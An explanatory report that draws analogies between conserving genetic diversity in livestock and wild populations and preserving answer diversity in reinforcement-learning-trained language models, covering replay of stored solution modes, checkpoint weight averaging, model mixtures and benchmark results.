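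Frozen semen, which breeders have used since the 1950s, protects genetic variants from both selection and drift. *Impact of the use of cryobank samples in a selected cattle breed* describes a bull of the French Abondance breed, born in 1977 and rarely used in the 1980s. Between 2004 and 2007, breeders used his semen to produce 20 young bulls. According to *Reintroducing genetic diversity in populations from cryopreserved material*, old semen can bring back lost variation, and planned matings can make up its lag in production traits within a few generations. A sire that breeders once used heavily is a poor choice, because he may mate with his own descendants. If a varied store supplies some of the parents in every generation, diversity settles above zero instead of continuing to shrink, so the effective size, measured by the long-run rate of loss, is infinite.

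Dividing a population into groups has two opposite effects. Each group is smaller and loses its own variation faster, but different groups keep different variants by chance. If all groups contribute equally to the next generation, the effective size of the whole is

N / (1 − F),

where N is the total number of animals and F is the share of diversity that lies between groups. Wright calculated that groups drift towards fixation if they exchange less than one migrant every other generation, and *Migration and inbreeding* quotes his remark that this holds "regardless of the size of the subgroup". Mills and Allendorf, in *La regla de un-migrante-por-generacion en conservacion y manejo*, examine the common rule of one migrant per generation, which keeps most variation within groups but still lets them diverge. In Wright's model this rule gives F = 0.2, so the whole has an effective size of 1.25N.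 Real populations may need more migrants. Vucetich and Waite (2000), in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient*, estimated that about 60% of 44 animal populations fluctuated enough to need more than ten.

One migrant can restore some kinds of variety better than others. *A single migrant enhances the genetic diversity of an inbred puma population* follows a male that entered an isolated population and had at least 11 offspring. Pair diversity rose until it no longer differed significantly from the neighbouring population's. The number of variants also rose but remained lower than the neighbouring population's.

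### Replaying one answer per mode

Replay is the closest counterpart to frozen semen. In the version that d'Aliberti and colleagues developed, the training program keeps a store of correct answers for each training prompt. When a mode first appears, the program saves one example of it, up to 16 modes per prompt. At each update, the program takes the next non-empty store in a fixed rotation and trains the policy to reproduce its examples, alongside the usual reward training. The loss is

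L = −(1/k) × Σ log π(e_c) / |e_c|,

where k is the number of modes in the store, e_c is the example of mode c, π(e_c) is the policy's probability of producing it, and |e_c| is its length in tokens. This is SFT on the policy's own successes. A mode found once counts as much as one found a thousand times, much as a zoo gives each founder an equal contribution.

The researchers call the method Re:Max when they add this loss to MaxRL, and Re:Dr when they add it to Dr.GRPO. Suppose each mode has its own logit and the replay loss has weight λ. Replay then changes the logit of a stored mode with probability p at the rate

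λ × (1/k − p).

As p approaches zero, this push approaches λ/k, while the push from ordinary policy gradient vanishes. d'Aliberti and colleagues use this to prove that if the store and λ are fixed, no stored mode's probability can fall below some positive floor.

The floor in the proof can be extremely low. It is about one in eight billion when two stored modes have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the replay weight is 0.1 and the reward weight is 1. But the same equations imply that wrong answers die out and the stored modes approach equal shares. They also imply that correct modes missing from a fixed store eventually lose their probability to the stored ones. The store holds at most 16 modes, and the easiest Python factors problems have 229 known modes on average, so a full store would hold about 7% of them.

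In this simplified model, replaying stored answers is the same as adding a forward-KL penalty towards an even mixture of the stored modes. The stored answers correspond to immigrants in selection theory.

### Results on ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained models with and without replay, using the same number of updates and new samples. They tested them on new problems, for which the stores held no answers. The table shows how much replay added, averaged over ModeBench's tasks.

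| Model | Added to Dr.GRPO: pass@8, pair diversity | Added to MaxRL: pass@8, pair diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +34 points, +0.29 | +31 points, +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44 points, +0.27 | +13 points, +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28 points, +0.13 | +15 points, +0.09 |

On the smallest model, the researchers also compared Re:Max with other methods, including some that reward rare answers. Relative to Dr.GRPO, Re:Max raised pair diversity by 0.32. GAPO, which adjusts rewards by how often each mode appears in the current group, raised it by 0.23. SetPO, which rewards answers for adding to a group's variety, raised it by 0.07. No other method, including UCPO, raised it by more than 0.02. GAPO did best on PantryPlan, the meal-planning task. The researchers did not tune the comparison methods for ModeBench, so better settings might narrow the gap.

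Two further experiments separate the benefits of storing answers from those of weighting them equally. When the researchers stored only the first correct mode for each prompt, average pair diversity was 0.22, compared with almost zero for Dr.GRPO and 0.37 for full replay. More than half of the gain came from storing that one answer per prompt. The answers stored for different prompts may have been different kinds of solution, which the model could then use on new problems. In the other experiment, weighting modes equally produced 0.32 more modes per eight attempts than weighting them based on how often the policy found each one, with no clear change in accuracy.

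Replay also gives the policy something to learn from when a group provides no signal. On Python factors, only 1.5% of Dr.GRPO's groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. The extra signal from replay probably explains part of the gain in accuracy. Replay increased training time by 2.4%, and giving Dr.GRPO 50% more samples did not close the gap.

Accuracy and variety did not always improve together. In single runs with a seven-billion-parameter model on MathIR, the equation-solving task, the model trained with MaxRL ended up solving no test problems within eight attempts. The model trained with Re:Max solved 74%, but its pair diversity was only 0.02. On PantryPlan, replay made little difference to either measure.

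A KL penalty can do better than Re:Dr when the starting model is varied. On PantryPlan, the smallest model began with a pair diversity of 0.91. With a KL penalty of β = 0.3, it finished at 0.93 and solved 83% of problems within eight attempts (pass@8), while with Re:Dr it finished at 0.56 and solved 80%. On MathIR, however, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 21%, compared with 82% for Re:Dr. The penalty preserves what the reference model does, whereas replay can also preserve solutions that the policy discovers during training. Neither method can preserve a mode that the policy has never produced.

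### Averaging early and late weights

Developers can also store a whole model. Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint from the same SFT run, with equal weight. This resembles crossing today's cattle with a stored ancestor, although averaging blends every parameter instead of passing on whole genes. The method, WiSE-FT, originally averaged a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

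They trained Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B on mathematics for ten passes over the data. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. With a suitable mixture, the averaged model had higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH500, choosing among many attempts by majority vote or with a reward model worked 5% to 7% better with the averaged Gemma model than with the late checkpoint. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

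To explain the result, Dang and colleagues look at how success varies between problems. If e is the average error rate and V is the variance of the success rate across problems, average pass@2 is exactly

1 − (e² + V).

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in pass@2. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@2 of 75%, while one that always solves the first and never solves the second has a pass@2 of 50%. Longer SFT lowered e but raised V, because the model increasingly repeated one answer per problem, whether right or wrong. Raising the temperature had the opposite effect, and averaging the weights lowered both e and V.

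These gains do not show that the averaged model uses a greater number of correct methods, since pass@k depends only on the chance of a correct answer. In these experiments, averaging repaired a loss caused by SFT, so they do not show whether averaging models from before and after reward training would work as well.

Averaging two models works only if their weights are compatible. Swapping two internal units in a neural network, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original network with the swapped one makes the two units identical. Checkpoints from one run usually remain close enough to average, but models trained from different random starting points usually do not. The early checkpoint must also still have the variety that later training removes, so a developer has to save it before that variety is lost.

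### Sampling from separately trained models

Separate models need no compatible weights, because a program can simply pick one of them at random for each answer. With m models, the pair diversity of the mixture is

(w + (m − 1) × b) / m,

where w is the average pair diversity within a model and b is the average chance that answers from two different models differ. Suppose chance alone makes each model settle on one answer, and the starting model had a pair diversity of 0.62. Each model then has no variety of its own, but two together have a pair diversity of 0.31, five have 0.50 and ten have 0.56. If selection or a head start leads them all to the same answer, the mixture has none, however many models there are.

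The available evidence suggests modest gains. D'Aliberti and colleagues compared portfolios of four correct answers. Portfolios with two answers from each of two frontier models had 0.07 to 0.18 more modes than the average for portfolios drawn from only one of them. Those models came from different companies or generations. Copies of one model trained on the same reward would probably agree more often, as in the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, where a modest initial advantage determined the outcome of every run.

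Developers may therefore have to create the differences deliberately, for instance by using different teachers for SFT or different reward models. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A and the other 40% always prefer B. A single policy trained with a reward model based on all the raters would give A nearly every time. If each group had its own reward model and policy, one policy would learn to give A and the other B, and using them 60% and 40% of the time would reproduce the split. This becomes impractical when raters divide along different lines on every question.

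Variety between models also doesn't help someone who uses only one of them. Conservationists likewise have to weigh variation between groups against variation within them. In simulations reported in *Optimal Management of Genetic Diversity in Subdivided Populations*, giving all the weight to differences between groups reduced the variation within them. Migrants carry genes from one group to another, and a developer could do something similar for language models by adding an answer that one model discovers to another model's replay store. The second model could then practise a mode it had never found itself, though adding every discovery to every store would make the models more alike.

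### Replay with a learned reward

In preference training, no program can confirm that an answer is good or identify its mode. Developers could store answers that score above a threshold and use a classifier, such as the one in DARLING, to check whether each differs from those already stored. The results would depend heavily on which answers the classifier treats as the same. On harder Python factors problems, Re:Dr produced 0.43 more modes per eight attempts than Dr.GRPO. The advantage shrank to 0.08 when d'Aliberti and colleagues treated the two factors in a pair, such as 3 and 5 for 15, as the same solution.

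Errors in the reward model are a greater danger, because an overrated answer, once stored, becomes a permanent training example. A second reward model or human raters could check answers before the program stores them. They would have to approve at most 6,144 answers per task for a training set the size of ModeBench's, which has 384 prompts per task and 16 modes per prompt.

One stored example may be enough to represent a colouring or an expression in ModeBench, where answers are at most a few hundred tokens. With longer texts, such as poems, repeated training on a single example could teach the policy to recite it instead of writing others of its kind. Storing several examples of each mode, and dividing the mode's weight among them, should reduce this risk.

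Replay would not make the modes equally common if one of them still earned a higher reward. Replay acts like a forward-KL penalty, so at λ = 0.1 a 60/40 preference between two stored answers would leave the less popular one with only 11% of the probability. Developers could bring the shares closer to equal by increasing λ or by giving every answer above the quality threshold the same reward.
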